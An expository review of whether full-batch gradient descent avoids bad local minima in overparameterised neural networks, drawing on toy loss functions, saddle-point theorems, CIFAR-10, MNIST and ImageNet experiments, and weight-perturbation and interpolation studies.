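# Does full-batch gradient descent avoid bad local minima in overparameterised deep networks?

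## What would it mean for gradient descent to get stuck?

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training means choosing the weights so that the function's outputs match a set of examples. Nearly all training uses some form of gradient descent, which changes the weights a little at a time in the direction that most reduces a measure of mismatch. For a network with more than one layer, this measure is not convex, so its graph over the weights is not a single bowl. A method that only goes downhill could get stuck in a dip well above the lowest point. This worry goes back at least to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*, according to *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020).

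Deep networks with more weights than training examples usually reach almost zero error on those examples. One explanation is that noise helps. Ordinary training computes each step from a small random sample of the data, and the resulting noise might shake the weights out of poor local minima. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the data at every step, which removes this noise and so tests the explanation. In *Theory of Deep Learning II*, Liao and Poggio (2017) ran this test on an image classifier and reported encountering no local minima. How much such a report proves depends on what "stuck" means, and researchers use the word loosely.

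### Weights, loss and steps

Let w be the list of all the weights and f(w; x) the network's output on an input x. The network computes this output in layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every sum. The function is most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images in this research, applies the same small filter of weights at every position in the image. It can therefore respond to a pattern wherever it appears, and it uses far fewer weights than a network with separate ones for each pixel.

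The training loss L(w) is the average, over the training examples, of a penalty for the gap between the network's output and the correct answer. When the answers are numbers, the penalty is usually the squared difference. When they are classes, it is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Training error is the share of training examples that the network classifies wrongly. Because it changes only in jumps, it gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so training lowers the loss instead. Training error can be zero while the training loss is still positive.

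One step of gradient descent is

w(t+1) = w(t) − h ∇L(w(t)),

where ∇L, the gradient, lists the slope of the loss in each weight and h is the step size, also known as the learning rate. In full-batch gradient descent ∇L is the exact gradient over the whole training set. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and it can contain very different amounts of movement. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 50,000 training images; with batches of 100, the size Liao and Poggio used, an epoch of SGD contains 500 steps, and an epoch of full-batch gradient descent contains one. Theorists often study gradient flow, the continuous downhill path that full-batch gradient descent approaches as h goes to zero.

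A network is overparameterised when it has more weights than the data can determine, but authors count this differently. Liao and Poggio compare the number of weights (188,810) with the number of images (50,000). But if the same network must produce ten exact output numbers for each image, the data impose 500,000 conditions, more than the number of weights. Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, compares the number of units in a single layer with the number of examples. A theorem about networks that are overparameterised by one count may not apply to networks overparameterised by another.

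### Where descent can stop

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops moving if it reaches one. A global minimum is a setting with the lowest loss of all, and a local minimum is a setting whose loss is no higher than that of any nearby setting. A bad local minimum, also called "spurious" or "suboptimal", is a local minimum whose loss is above the lowest achievable loss. A saddle point is a critical point where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

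Sun and colleagues illustrate these with about the smallest network there is: one input, one hidden unit with no nonlinearity, one output, and a single training example whose input and answer are both 1. The output is the product of the two weights, and the loss is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

The loss (ab − 1)² has slopes 2b(ab − 1) in a and 2a(ab − 1) in b. Both slopes are zero only at the origin and along the curve ab = 1. Every point on the curve is a global minimum because the loss there is zero. The origin, where the loss is 1, is a saddle point because moving away from it lowers the loss along a = b and raises it along a = −b. This loss therefore has no bad local minima.

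Gradient descent can still get stuck at the saddle. Let r = 1 − ab. One step of size h multiplies the sum a + b by 1 + 2hr and the difference a − b by 1 − 2hr. If the sum is exactly zero, it stays zero, and the weights never leave the line a = −b. On this line r = 1 + a², so with a small step size the weights shrink at every step. Starting from (1, −1) with h = 0.1, the loss goes 4, 1.85, 1.42 and keeps falling towards 1, but never below it, as the weights approach the saddle.

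A starting point drawn from any ordinary continuous distribution misses the line a = −b with probability one, because the line has zero area. A finite step can still jump onto the line. With h = 0.1, the start (√6, √6) lands exactly on the origin after one step, and every start with ab = 6 lands somewhere on the line. But the curve ab = 6 also has zero area, and Moon (2026), in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*, proved that the starts that reach such a zero-area set after any number of steps also form a set of zero area. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, proved that for this loss, almost every start has a critical step size below which gradient descent reaches a global minimum.

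The same reasoning applies with many more than two weights. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) considers strict saddles, which are critical points where the loss curves downward in at least one direction. Near such a point, each step magnifies any displacement along the downward direction (by a factor of about 1 + 2h in the example), so only starts with no displacement in that direction can end there. The paper proves that gradient descent from a random start converges to a given strict saddle with probability zero, provided that the gradient changes at a bounded rate and the step size is below the inverse of the bound. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to saddles that form continuous sets. Neither result needs noise during training, because the starting weights are random.

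One gap in the theorem, however, is that it covers only saddles with downward curvature. If the example has a third weight, so that the loss is (abc − 1)², all the second derivatives at the origin vanish. The origin is then a saddle that Lee and colleagues' result does not cover.

Gradient descent can also look stuck when it is only slow. If the two-weight example starts at (1, −0.99), just off the dangerous line, again with h = 0.1, the loss falls quickly to about 1.08 by the fifth step but only reaches 0.88 by the twentieth. It then drops below 0.01 by the thirty-second step. An experimenter who stopped at step 15 would have seen a flat curve and could easily have reported a bad local minimum, although this landscape has none.

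### Three claims that look alike

Writers on this subject move easily between three statements:

- The landscape contains no bad local minimum.
- The landscape contains no bad valley, that is, no region from which every path to the lowest loss has to go uphill somewhere.
- Gradient descent from the usual random starting weights does not end in a bad local minimum.

The first two are about the shape of a function, and theorems mostly address these. The third also depends on the algorithm, the step size and the distribution of starting weights. Experiments provide evidence only about the third, and only for the networks and data tested.

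Examples of sliding from one meaning to another are easy to find. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), a paper on networks that learn to satisfy physical equations, lists theorems showing that overparameterised networks have no bad minima under certain assumptions. It then gives these theorems as a reason why non-convexity need not harm training, though it adds that some practical problems do have poor local minima. This inference is natural, but the absence of bad minima is not enough to support it.

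Nguyen illustrates why with a simple curve. It dips to zero in the middle, rises to a hump on either side, and beyond each hump slopes gently down forever towards some height above zero. Its only local minimum is the global one. But the outer slopes are bad valleys with no minimum in them, so gradient descent that starts on one moves outward forever and never reaches a height near zero.

Ruling out bad valleys is not sufficient either. Sun and colleagues plot the loss of a single unit with an unusual nonlinearity, which is (1 + a(b − 1)²/8)². The point a = b = 1 is a bad local minimum, because the loss there is 1 and the added term cannot be negative while a is positive. It is not in a bad valley, because a path leads from it to zero loss without the loss ever rising. Lowering a to −1 with b held at 1 keeps the loss at 1, and increasing b then lowers it to zero. Gradient descent does not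 take this path. Under gradient flow, every start with a greater than |b − 1|/√2 converges to a point on the line b = 1, where the loss is 1. These starts fill a wedge of the plane, so a random start has a real chance of being one of them.

Conversely, gradient descent can do well on a landscape that contains bad minima. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, studied two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network with 17 hidden units. They simulated gradient flow from 10,000 random starts for each size of learner. The learner reached the global minimum in 13.09% of runs with 17 hidden units, 59.29% with 18 and 99.63% with 19. Bad minima still existed at 19 units, but only a few dozen runs ended in them.

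These numbers are for a loss averaged over all possible inputs, so there is no training set to fit, and Huang and colleagues count overparameterisation in units beyond the teacher's. The 99.63% may also be at the favourable end of the range, since their separate comparison of optimisers gives plain gradient descent 77.50% at the same size. An earlier paper, *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN* (2017), proves the same pattern for a small convolutional network. Gradient descent can end at a global optimum or at a bad local minimum, and it reaches the global optimum from any start that satisfies three conditions relating the initial weights to the target weights.

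### When there is no minimum to reach

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, there is no global minimum to reach if the network can classify every training example correctly. Take two classes, and let m be the margin by which the network's score favours the correct one. The loss on that example is log(1 + e^(−m)), about 0.31 at m = 1, 0.007 at m = 5 and 0.00005 at m = 10. It always falls as the margin grows, but it is positive for every finite margin. Once every training example is classified correctly, doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin and so lowers the loss. Repeated doubling brings the loss as close to zero as one likes, but no finite weights attain zero. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) gives this argument for linear classifiers. *Theory IIIb* (Poggio, Liao and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about deep networks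 and describes a valley whose floor slopes slightly downward as the weights grow.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses gradient descent on such a slope in the linear case. The weights grow without limit while their direction settles very slowly, and the loss keeps falling long after the training error has reached zero. A finite minimum can exist if training penalises large weights, or if the data contain contradictory examples, such as the same image with two different labels.

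When Liao and Poggio describe a classifier trained with cross-entropy as sitting "at a global minimum", they can only mean that the training loss was close to zero. Definitions have to be adjusted for the same reason. *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (2018), which treats cross-entropy, defines the absence of bad valleys by paths along which the loss never rises and comes arbitrarily close to zero, without having to reach it. Training of this kind has no natural end, so the gradient is small but not zero whenever the experimenter stops. A small gradient looks much the same on the long slope towards zero loss as it does near a saddle.

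## Does full-batch gradient descent reach low training error on convolutional networks?

For convolutional networks, the claim that full-batch gradient descent does not get stuck goes back to Liao and Poggio's CIFAR-10 run. Their small, plain network has five layers of 3×3 filters with a stride of 2 (moving two pixels at a time), which reduce a 32×32 image to a single position. Between layers, batch normalisation rescales each filter's responses to mean zero and variance one over a batch of images, without the usual learned scale and shift. They trained without data augmentation (randomly flipped or shifted copies of the images), so the training loss was a fixed function of the network's 188,810 weights.

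Full-batch gradient descent from random weights did not get stuck in any local minimum, which Liao and Poggio called surprising. The trained network misclassified about 40% of the test images, compared with 32% after SGD and 90% for guessing. Full-batch training may have done worse than SGD because it found a worse solution, or only because it had trained less.

The published details do not settle whether full-batch gradient descent reaches low training error on convolutional networks. The paper gives neither the step size nor the number of steps. Perturbed copies of the network were split off during the run, the last at epoch 200, so the run lasted at least 200 steps. SGD in the same paper takes more than 200 steps in half an epoch. The training errors appear as labels on a plot of the path, and the text gives no final figure.

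Beyond this one run, they claim that a network trained "long enough with small enough learning rates" always reaches zero training error and negligible cross-entropy loss. As stated, the claim is almost impossible to refute, because any stalled run can be blamed on too few steps or too large a learning rate.

The zero-error network that they study most closely was also not trained by full-batch gradient descent alone. This network, which they call the final model, had 60 epochs (30,000 steps) of SGD before its 400 steps of full-batch gradient descent. In one version of the experiment, the training error reached zero after 372 of the full-batch steps. Full-batch gradient descent can evidently reach zero training error from a point that SGD has found, but this experiment doesn't show whether it can do so from a random start. Better evidence on that came four years later.

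### Stuck after 300 steps?

*Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a network needs mini-batch noise to do well on new images. It also reports the training loss of several full-batch recipes on CIFAR-10. The main network is ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with shortcut connections that add the input of each pair of layers to their output. It has about 11 million weights, or some 220 per training image.

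The baseline is a well-tuned SGD recipe that runs for 300 epochs with batches of 128. It uses momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, and weight decay, a small penalty on large weights. The step size rises to 0.1 and then shrinks smoothly to zero. The full-batch runs use the same recipe, but with the whole training set as a single batch. The table gives averages over about five runs. Validation accuracy is the share of held-out images that the network classifies correctly.

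| Training | Steps | Training loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, SGD's recipe | 300 | 0.521 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 0.0353 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 0.00173 | 93.85% |
| Clipping and a gradient penalty, blocks of 128 | 3,000 | 0.00161 | 95.54% |
| Clipping and a gradient penalty, blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 0.00158 | 95.68% |

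The 300-step run looks like a clear case of getting stuck. Its final loss was 0.521, about 300 times SGD's. A network that gave the correct class a probability of 59% on every image would have the same loss, so this run was far from fitting the data.

But the comparison is uneven, because the full-batch run took fewer steps than the 390 that SGD takes in the first of its 300 epochs. The recipe also shrinks the step size to zero by the last step, so the weights stop moving and the loss curve flattens whether or not the gradient is small. A flat end to the curve is therefore not evidence of a local minimum.

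With 3,000 steps the loss fell to 0.0353, about 15 times lower than in the shorter run. The improvement is not due to length alone, because Geiping and colleagues also changed the step size. In the longer run the step size rises to 0.4 over the first 400 steps and is still about 0.11 at the end. Training is unstable at these step sizes, and the loss occasionally jumps, then quickly returns to its earlier value and keeps falling.

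Gradient clipping prevents most of this. If the gradient over the whole training set is longer than 0.25, the algorithm shortens it to 0.25 and keeps its direction. With a step size of 0.4, a single gradient can therefore move the weights by at most 0.1, before momentum. Clipping adds no randomness and is equivalent to taking a smaller step wherever the slope is steep. With clipping, the loss reached 0.00173, about the same as SGD, in 39 times fewer steps but ten times as many passes through the data. Including the weight penalty, which both methods also minimise, the full-batch run ended well below SGD, at 0.0170 against 0.0976.

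The longer runs started afresh, so they do not show that a path to lower loss existed from the weights at step 300. Other results also suggest that the problem was the training recipe rather than the loss landscape. Gradient clipping alone, still with only 300 steps, raised validation accuracy from 75.42% to 84.40% in a single run. If the problem were a lack of noise, adding noise should have helped, but adding small random numbers to the full-batch gradient lowered accuracy to 61.41%, and multiplying the gradient by random factors raised it only to 79.25%. Neither kind of noise copies the structure of mini-batch noise, so this is weaker evidence than the clipped run.

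A loss that stays flat for a long time can also drop without any change to the training recipe. *Exploring Landscapes for Better Minima along Valleys* (2025) trained a basic network on a simple regression task with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The loss dropped suddenly in all three runs with batches of 32,768, but in none of the three with batches of 256. The large-batch runs needed around 2,000 epochs, and the small-batch runs 20 or fewer. The researchers remark that they would ordinarily have stopped training before the drop. Batches of 32,768 still leave some noise if the dataset is larger than that, but stopping too early is also a risk with full-batch training.

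Small steps, the other half of Liao and Poggio's condition, also have a drawback. When Geiping and colleagues cut the step size to 0.05, 0.01 or 0.005, the jumps in the loss disappeared, but in most cases training was too slow to match the larger step size within 3,000 steps.

### The gradient penalty

The last two rows of the table add a term to the loss. Earlier analyses of SGD had found that its average path, with step size h, approximately descends not L but

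L(w) + (h/4) · (1/M) Σ ‖∇L_B(w)‖²,

where the sum runs over the M mini-batches B and L_B is the loss on one of them. SGD acts as if it paid a fine for every batch whose own gradient is large. In full-batch gradient descent there is only one batch, and the fine applies only to the total gradient. Geiping and colleagues put the missing term back by hand, computed over fixed blocks of images that they never reshuffled, so that it introduced no randomness.

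The difference between the two penalties is clear when two blocks have gradients of +5 and −5 in some weight. The gradients sum to zero, so plain full-batch descent stops there, but the penalty on the individual block gradients is still large. At weights that fit every example exactly, each block's gradient is zero, so this penalty is zero too.

This makes the penalised runs a poor test of whether the original landscape traps gradient descent. The penalty raises the loss at critical points where the examples' gradients cancel out, but leaves exact fits unchanged. In practice it barely changed the training loss, which went from 0.00173 to 0.00158, while validation accuracy rose from 93.85% to 95.68%. Doubling the step size to 0.8 helped only with the penalty; without it, accuracy fell slightly, to 93.75%. The clipped run without the penalty is therefore the relevant evidence on whether gradient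 descent reaches low training loss.

### Removing the remaining randomness

All the runs in the table used random augmentation. At each step, the program randomly flips each image, pads its border by four pixels and cuts out a random 32×32 window. Each image therefore has 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 possible versions, which makes 8.1 million in total. A "full-batch" step uses only one version of each image, so it is strictly an SGD step with a batch of 50,000 drawn from those 8.1 million. The gradient is still a noisy estimate, although much of the usual noise is gone.

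Geiping and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on fixed data. Using the original 50,000 images and no randomness, full-batch gradient descent with clipping and the penalty reached a validation accuracy of 89.17%. On the same images, SGD reached 84.32% with its usual settings and 90.07% with a doubled step size. The choice of step size affected accuracy more here than the choice between noisy and exact gradients.

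They also made ten random versions of each image before training and used the same ones throughout. On these 500,000 images, full-batch gradient descent reached 95.11% with clipping and the penalty, but 88.44% without them (one run each). SGD reached 95.20% on the same images.

Graphics processors add a little noise to the gradient because they do not always sum numbers in the same order. Recomputing a full-batch gradient changed it by about one part in three million, whereas two mini-batch gradients differed by about 5%. Forcing the processors to compute deterministically, or with twice as many digits, did not significantly change the accuracies.

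These are the cleanest full-batch runs of the set, but the team published training losses only for the runs with random augmentation. For the runs on fixed data, it published only validation accuracies. A network that classifies 95% of unseen images correctly has almost certainly fitted its training images at least that well, which rules out a bad stall. Its training loss probably fell as low as SGD's, but that is an inference.

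The same caution applies to the other networks they trained with random augmentation, which include two deeper ResNets (ResNet-50 and ResNet-152) and DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. With the final recipe all three reached about 96%, slightly better than with SGD. At 300 steps they had looked bad, and ResNet-50 had reached only 55.03%. (The 300-step figures for ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 are identical down to the spread, 77.26 ± 0.28, so one of them may be a copying slip.)

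VGG-16, an older design without shortcuts, performed worst. Its accuracy after 300 steps averaged 46.95% with a standard deviation of 19.51 points, which suggests that some runs had barely begun to learn. The longer recipe raised its accuracy to 89.36%. The clipping threshold of 0.25 was too tight for VGG-16 to make enough progress, so the team raised it to 1.0. With clipping and the penalty, VGG-16 reached 93.91%, half a point below SGD.

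### Handwritten digits and a million photographs

MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, is the easiest of the standard datasets. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, compared full-batch gradient descent with SGD on its first 10,000 images, because a full batch of more would not fit into their graphics memory. (Their table gives the full batch as 10^5 images, which must be a slip, as MNIST has only 60,000 for training.) Over six runs for each of three convolutional networks, test accuracy was:

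| Network | Full batch | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a classic small network | 97.85% | 97.87% |
| mLeNet, a reduced LeNet | 97.75% | 98.52% |
| sNIN, a small "network in network" | 96.89% | 98.41% |

SGD did better than full-batch gradient descent in two of the three comparisons, by 0.8 and 1.5 points of test accuracy. Wu and colleagues concluded that mini-batch noise cannot be the main reason trained networks do well, because these gaps are small compared with the gap between a trained network and one that does no better than guessing. They compared only test accuracy, but a network that classifies 97% of new digits correctly cannot have stalled early in training. The result is weaker evidence about overparameterised networks, because mLeNet has 3,781 weights, fewer than the number of training images.

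*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports training results for a network on Color-MNIST, a version of MNIST with coloured digits in which colour can serve as a shortcut to the answer. Full-batch and mini-batch gradient descent both reached 100% training accuracy, and the loss fell to zero. Test accuracy was 97.10% for the full batch and 98.06% for batches of 128.

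The largest test is a full-batch run on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in a thousand classes. *The Limit of the Batch Size* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports training ResNet-50 with the entire set in each batch. The network has about 25 million weights, or 20 per image, but it must produce a thousand outputs per image. It is therefore not overparameterised by the stricter count, which compares weights with total outputs.

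For the same number of steps, the full batch gave a lower training loss than batches of 32,000. Removing minibatch noise therefore did not make the loss harder to lower, at least relative to a batch size that trains well. However, full-batch test accuracy was at most 71.1% within 15,000 epochs, while small batches reach the 75.9% target in 90. Adding random noise to the weights, gradients, layer outputs or labels did not improve test accuracy.

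You et al. inferred an inherent accuracy gap between full-batch and small-batch training that no existing technique could close. That conclusion did not hold on CIFAR-10. Their best full-batch accuracy with a ResNet-50 was 92.58% after 5,000 epochs, and a year later Geiping et al. reached 96.06% with the same type of network in 3,000 epochs. Neither team tried the later recipe on ImageNet, and few people would, because 15,000 passes through ImageNet take as much computation as 166 ordinary training runs.

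Several later papers reduce the computation by training on less data. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026), a study of an optimiser, could run full batches on Imagewoof, a set of dog photographs, only after discarding 95% of it. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) trains three network designs, one of them convolutional, on the first 5,000 images of CIFAR-10. *Edge Flow* (2026) comes closest to a pure test, using full-batch gradient descent at a fixed step size without augmentation or weight decay. It includes a ResNet with 293,000 weights, but the training set is 1,000 images in four classes.

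These papers study the path that gradient descent takes more than where it ends. On this question, they mostly offer a caution about reading loss curves. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes how the loss in full-batch training typically rises and falls over short stretches while declining over long ones. A temporary rise, like a plateau, is normal during this decline.

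### Ingredients other than the gradient

The successful runs add other techniques to gradient descent, most obviously momentum. Geiping and colleagues used a momentum factor of 0.9, which on a constant slope builds up to steps ten times longer than the current gradient alone would give. The accumulated momentum can carry the weights through a shallow local minimum where plain gradient descent would stop.

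*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) suggests that momentum matters more without noise. It simulated small and large batches on a toy problem that is much steeper in one direction than in the other, multiplying the gradient by random factors that varied more for small batches. Momentum was necessary only when the noise was low. This result concerns speed rather than escape from minima, but it means that full-batch gradient descent can give quite different results with and without momentum in a fixed number of steps.

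Weight decay changes the function that the algorithm descends and also interacts with batch normalisation. Normalisation cancels any overall scaling of a layer's weights, so as decay shrinks the weights, a step of the same length changes their direction more. Geiping and colleagues note that for this reason the effective step size did not really fall during their 3,000 steps, although the nominal step size did.

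Batch normalisation is the least visible confound. It makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, so changing the batch size changes the loss function as well as the gradient noise. Geiping and colleagues dealt with this by normalising over blocks of 128 images and keeping the same images in each block for the whole run. Their full-batch loss is therefore deterministic, but it depends on how the data were divided into blocks. Liao and Poggio do not mention such a division. If they normalised over the full batch, their SGD and full-batch runs minimised slightly different losses.

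Group normalisation avoids the problem because it normalises within each image. *Momentum in large-batch training* (2026) switched to it for this reason when comparing batch sizes on ImageNet, though its largest batch, 4,096, is only 0.3% of the training set.

Most of the evidence also comes from two small image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and from networks that researchers had already designed to train easily with SGD. Other types of network may behave differently. In *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025), plain SGD trained a language model with 160 million weights poorly at large batch sizes, but came closer to Adam as the batches shrank. The paper also cites an earlier finding that SGD's disadvantage against Adam persists in full-batch training, which has no sampling noise.

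Finally, published runs are a selected sample. A researcher whose loss stalls will usually change the step size or the clipping threshold and try again, as happened with VGG-16, and may report only the version that worked. Geiping and colleagues are fairly open about such choices: they list variants that failed, and they disclose that when the loss jumped at the last step, they reported the run's best validation accuracy instead of the final one. Liao and Poggio do not say how many runs their word "always" is based on. Such tuning does not weaken the finding that full-batch gradient descent can reach a training loss as low as SGD's on these networks, but we cannot estimate from the published runs how often an untuned attempt fails.

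## What do perturbation and interpolation experiments show?

A training run's loss curve shows the loss only along the path the weights take. Perturbation and interpolation experiments explore the loss landscape away from that path. In a perturbation experiment, researchers add random noise to the weights and continue training to see where the network ends up. In an interpolation experiment, they mix the weights of two networks with the same architecture and measure the loss of the mixture without training it. Liao and Poggio did both, and concluded that the landscape of their network may be little more than a collection of basins, each with a flat floor at zero error.

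### Noise during full-batch training

They copied the weights from their full-batch CIFAR-10 run at epochs 0, 10, 50 and 200, added noise to each copy and continued full-batch gradient descent on it, while the main run continued without noise. A full-batch epoch is a single step, so three of the four branches began within the first 50 steps. The noise was Gaussian with mean zero, and its standard deviation in each layer was 0.25, 0.5 or 1 times that of the layer's weights.

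These are large disturbances. Random noise in a layer with thousands of weights is almost perpendicular to the layer's weight vector, so the three noise sizes rotate that vector by about 14, 27 and 45 degrees. Batch normalisation cancels the overall scale of the weights, so the angle is the relevant measure of the disturbance.

Almost every perturbation led to a different network. The same amount of noise had less effect later in training, and larger noise drove the branches further apart. The noise alone explains this separation, because a second full-batch run from the same weights would retrace the first almost exactly. The effect of added noise is harder to isolate with SGD. When Liao and Poggio restarted SGD four times from identical weights, the paths differed because each run drew different batches.

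They observed no local minima in any of these experiments. The branch at epoch 0 is effectively another random start close to the first, so the branches add a few starts to the evidence from the main run, but these starts are not independent.

They displayed the paths using multidimensional scaling, which places points in a plane so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. Each point represented one layer's weight vector at one epoch, and the original distance between two vectors was one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The maps show the main run and its branches as separate tracks, with training errors printed along them.

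Such a map shows errors only for networks that training visited. It gives no information about the loss between two tracks, so it would not reveal a local minimum there. The layout also distorts distances. For example, four noisy copies of one network are all about equally far from each other, but at most three points in a plane can be equidistant.

### Noise after training

To examine regions of low loss more closely, Liao and Poggio took three snapshots of a network trained mostly with SGD. They took one after 5 epochs of SGD, one after 30, and one of the final model, after 400 further full-batch steps. They made four noisy copies of each snapshot, with noise of 0.1 times each layer's standard deviation, and trained every copy for 200 full-batch steps. SGD had done the early training for all three snapshots, so it had largely determined the region in which each experiment took place.

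Gradient descent easily recovered from the perturbations, but the copies ended up at different weights. They also became somewhat similar but not identical classifiers, judging by which images each got right.

Another version of the experiment added noise at least ten times smaller, at 0.01 times the average magnitude of the weights, and then ran 400 full-batch steps. The final model's training error was zero immediately after the noise and stayed at zero during those steps. The four copies again ended at different weights.

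The zero error in the version with smaller noise is weak evidence about the wider landscape. A network that classifies all 50,000 images correctly has a positive margin on each, so a small enough change to the weights cannot flip any of them. Every zero-error classifier is therefore surrounded by others, whatever the landscape looks like elsewhere, and the experiment only gives a rough idea of how large that neighbourhood is. The larger noise is a better test because it is not guaranteed to leave the classifications unchanged.

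The copies did not return to the same weights because descent undoes only the part of a disturbance that changes the loss. For example, the two-weight loss (ab − 1)² from the first section has a curve of solutions. If a push moves the weights from the solution (1, 1) to (1.2, 1), gradient flow returns them to the curve at about (1.115, 0.897).

Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Deep Learning III*, repeatedly perturbed one network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. It has about 100,000 weights, or two per training image. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and full-batch gradient descent, without data augmentation or weight decay. The training error reached zero after roughly 1,800 steps. This is better evidence than anything in the 2017 paper that plain full-batch training can reach zero training error on a convolutional network,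 although it is one run.

From then on they added noise every 100 steps, at a quarter of each layer's standard deviation. In the fuller account in *Theory IIIb*, Poggio and colleagues stopped the noise at step 7,500, after about 57 perturbations, and compared the run with an undisturbed control. The training loss kept returning to its original level, so 100 steps were enough to recover from each perturbation. The norm of the weights (their overall length) and the test loss both rose.

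They had predicted this from the picture of a valley that curves upward in some directions and is flat in many others. Descent should push the weights back along the curved directions but leave the noise in the flat ones, so adding noise repeatedly should send the weights on a random walk along the valley floor. They also predicted that test error would rise, but in the text they report a rise in test *loss*. Loss can rise a great deal with no change in error if the network becomes more confident about a few images it misclassifies.

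The growing norm only weakly supports this picture. Each addition of perpendicular noise of this size increases the norm of a layer's weights by about 3% in any loss landscape, so the growth shows only that retraining did not undo these increases.

Poggio and colleagues ran the same test on a much simpler problem, fitting a polynomial of degree 39 to nine points of a sine wave, and saw similar behaviour. That problem's loss is convex, so it has no bad minima. The match supports the flat valley as a local description, but it doesn't help show whether gradient descent avoids bad minima, because the test can give the same result at a bad minimum. Sun and colleagues' example from the first section, (1 + a(b − 1)²/8)², has a bad local minimum at (1, 1). If noise moves the weights from there to (1.1, 1.2), gradient flow leads them back to the line b = 1, at a slightly different a, and the loss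 returns to 1. An experimenter would see quick recovery to the old loss at new weights, as in the networks.

### Averaging and the basin model

Liao and Poggio also averaged the weights of each branch with those of the main run at each epoch, and measured the training error of the averaged networks on all 50,000 images. In most cases the averaged network did about as well as the two it came from. The error rose, forming what they called "walls", only between runs that had become very different because the branch had split off very early or the noise had been very strong.

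Averaging two noisy copies of the epoch-30 or final model sometimes gave slightly lower error than either copy, which surprised the experimenters. Before retraining, this should be expected, because both copies are the same trained network plus independent noise. Averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of √2, so the average is closer to the trained network than either copy is. After retraining, the same applies to any noise that descent has not removed.

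One proposal is that the landscape is a set of basins. After a small perturbation the weights stay in their basin, and retraining returns them to its floor, though perhaps to a different part of it. A large perturbation moves them into another basin. Averaging the weights of two networks in the same basin gives a network whose error is about the average of theirs or lower, while averaging the weights of two networks from different basins gives a higher error than either had.

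Part of their case for basins is that adding significant noise to the weights almost never lowers the loss. They explain that if a basin narrows on the way down, even slightly in each direction, its volume shrinks enormously across 188,810 directions, so a random jump has almost no chance of landing at a lower loss.

But random noise raises the loss in many places that are not basins. Adding small noise with standard deviation σ to every weight changes the loss by about σ²/2 times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues on average, because the effect of the slope averages to zero. At a saddle point where the loss curves upward in 99 directions and equally strongly downward in one, this sum is positive, so noise usually raises the loss even though gradient descent would still find the way down.

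Liao and Poggio also considered a rival "basin-fractal" model, in which basins contain smaller basins at every level of loss. This model predicts walls between networks in the same large basin, even at low loss. They found none there, which favours simple basins, but they acknowledged that walls at low loss might be too flat to notice. They also doubted that the simple-basin model could completely describe the true landscape.

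The observation that early branches separate and late ones do not has held up better than the basin picture. Later work measures the wall between two networks by the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between them minus their average loss. *BUMP* (2026) traces this definition to a 2020 paper by Frankle and colleagues, who trained one network to a checkpoint, continued from there with two different data orders, and measured the barrier between the two results. According to *Model Merging* (2026), a review of ways to combine networks, Frankle and colleagues found that standard vision networks become stable early in training, after which different data orders lead to networks with almost no barrier between them.

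*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) removes all training noise from this experiment, so the perturbation is the only difference between parent and child. Under this test, training from random weights is chaotic, while training from pre-trained weights is stable. The early dynamics are therefore sensitive to small perturbations even without random batches.

*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the branching experiment with ResNet-20 and measures both loss and curvature along the lines between branches. When the branches split late enough, the loss stays low along the line, but the curvature rises away from the ends. Random steps raise the loss more where the curvature is higher, so noisy training tends to drift back towards the ends even though the loss along the line is flat. Liao and Poggio measured only errors, so they would have missed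 this.

### The line from start to finish

The oldest experiment of this kind mixes a trained network with its own starting weights. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, computed the loss at

w(α) = (1 − α) w_start + α w_end

for values of α from 0 to 1. For fully connected networks on MNIST the loss fell smoothly along the line and was close to convex, and a finer grid of 200 points revealed no hidden bumps. Seven kinds of model gave broadly the same result, and they concluded that "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize".

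They also found exceptions. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had a wide, low barrier near its starting weights. A generative model had a second local minimum with high error on the line, but a plot of the actual training path showed that SGD had passed well to one side of it. So a minimum on the line need not affect training.

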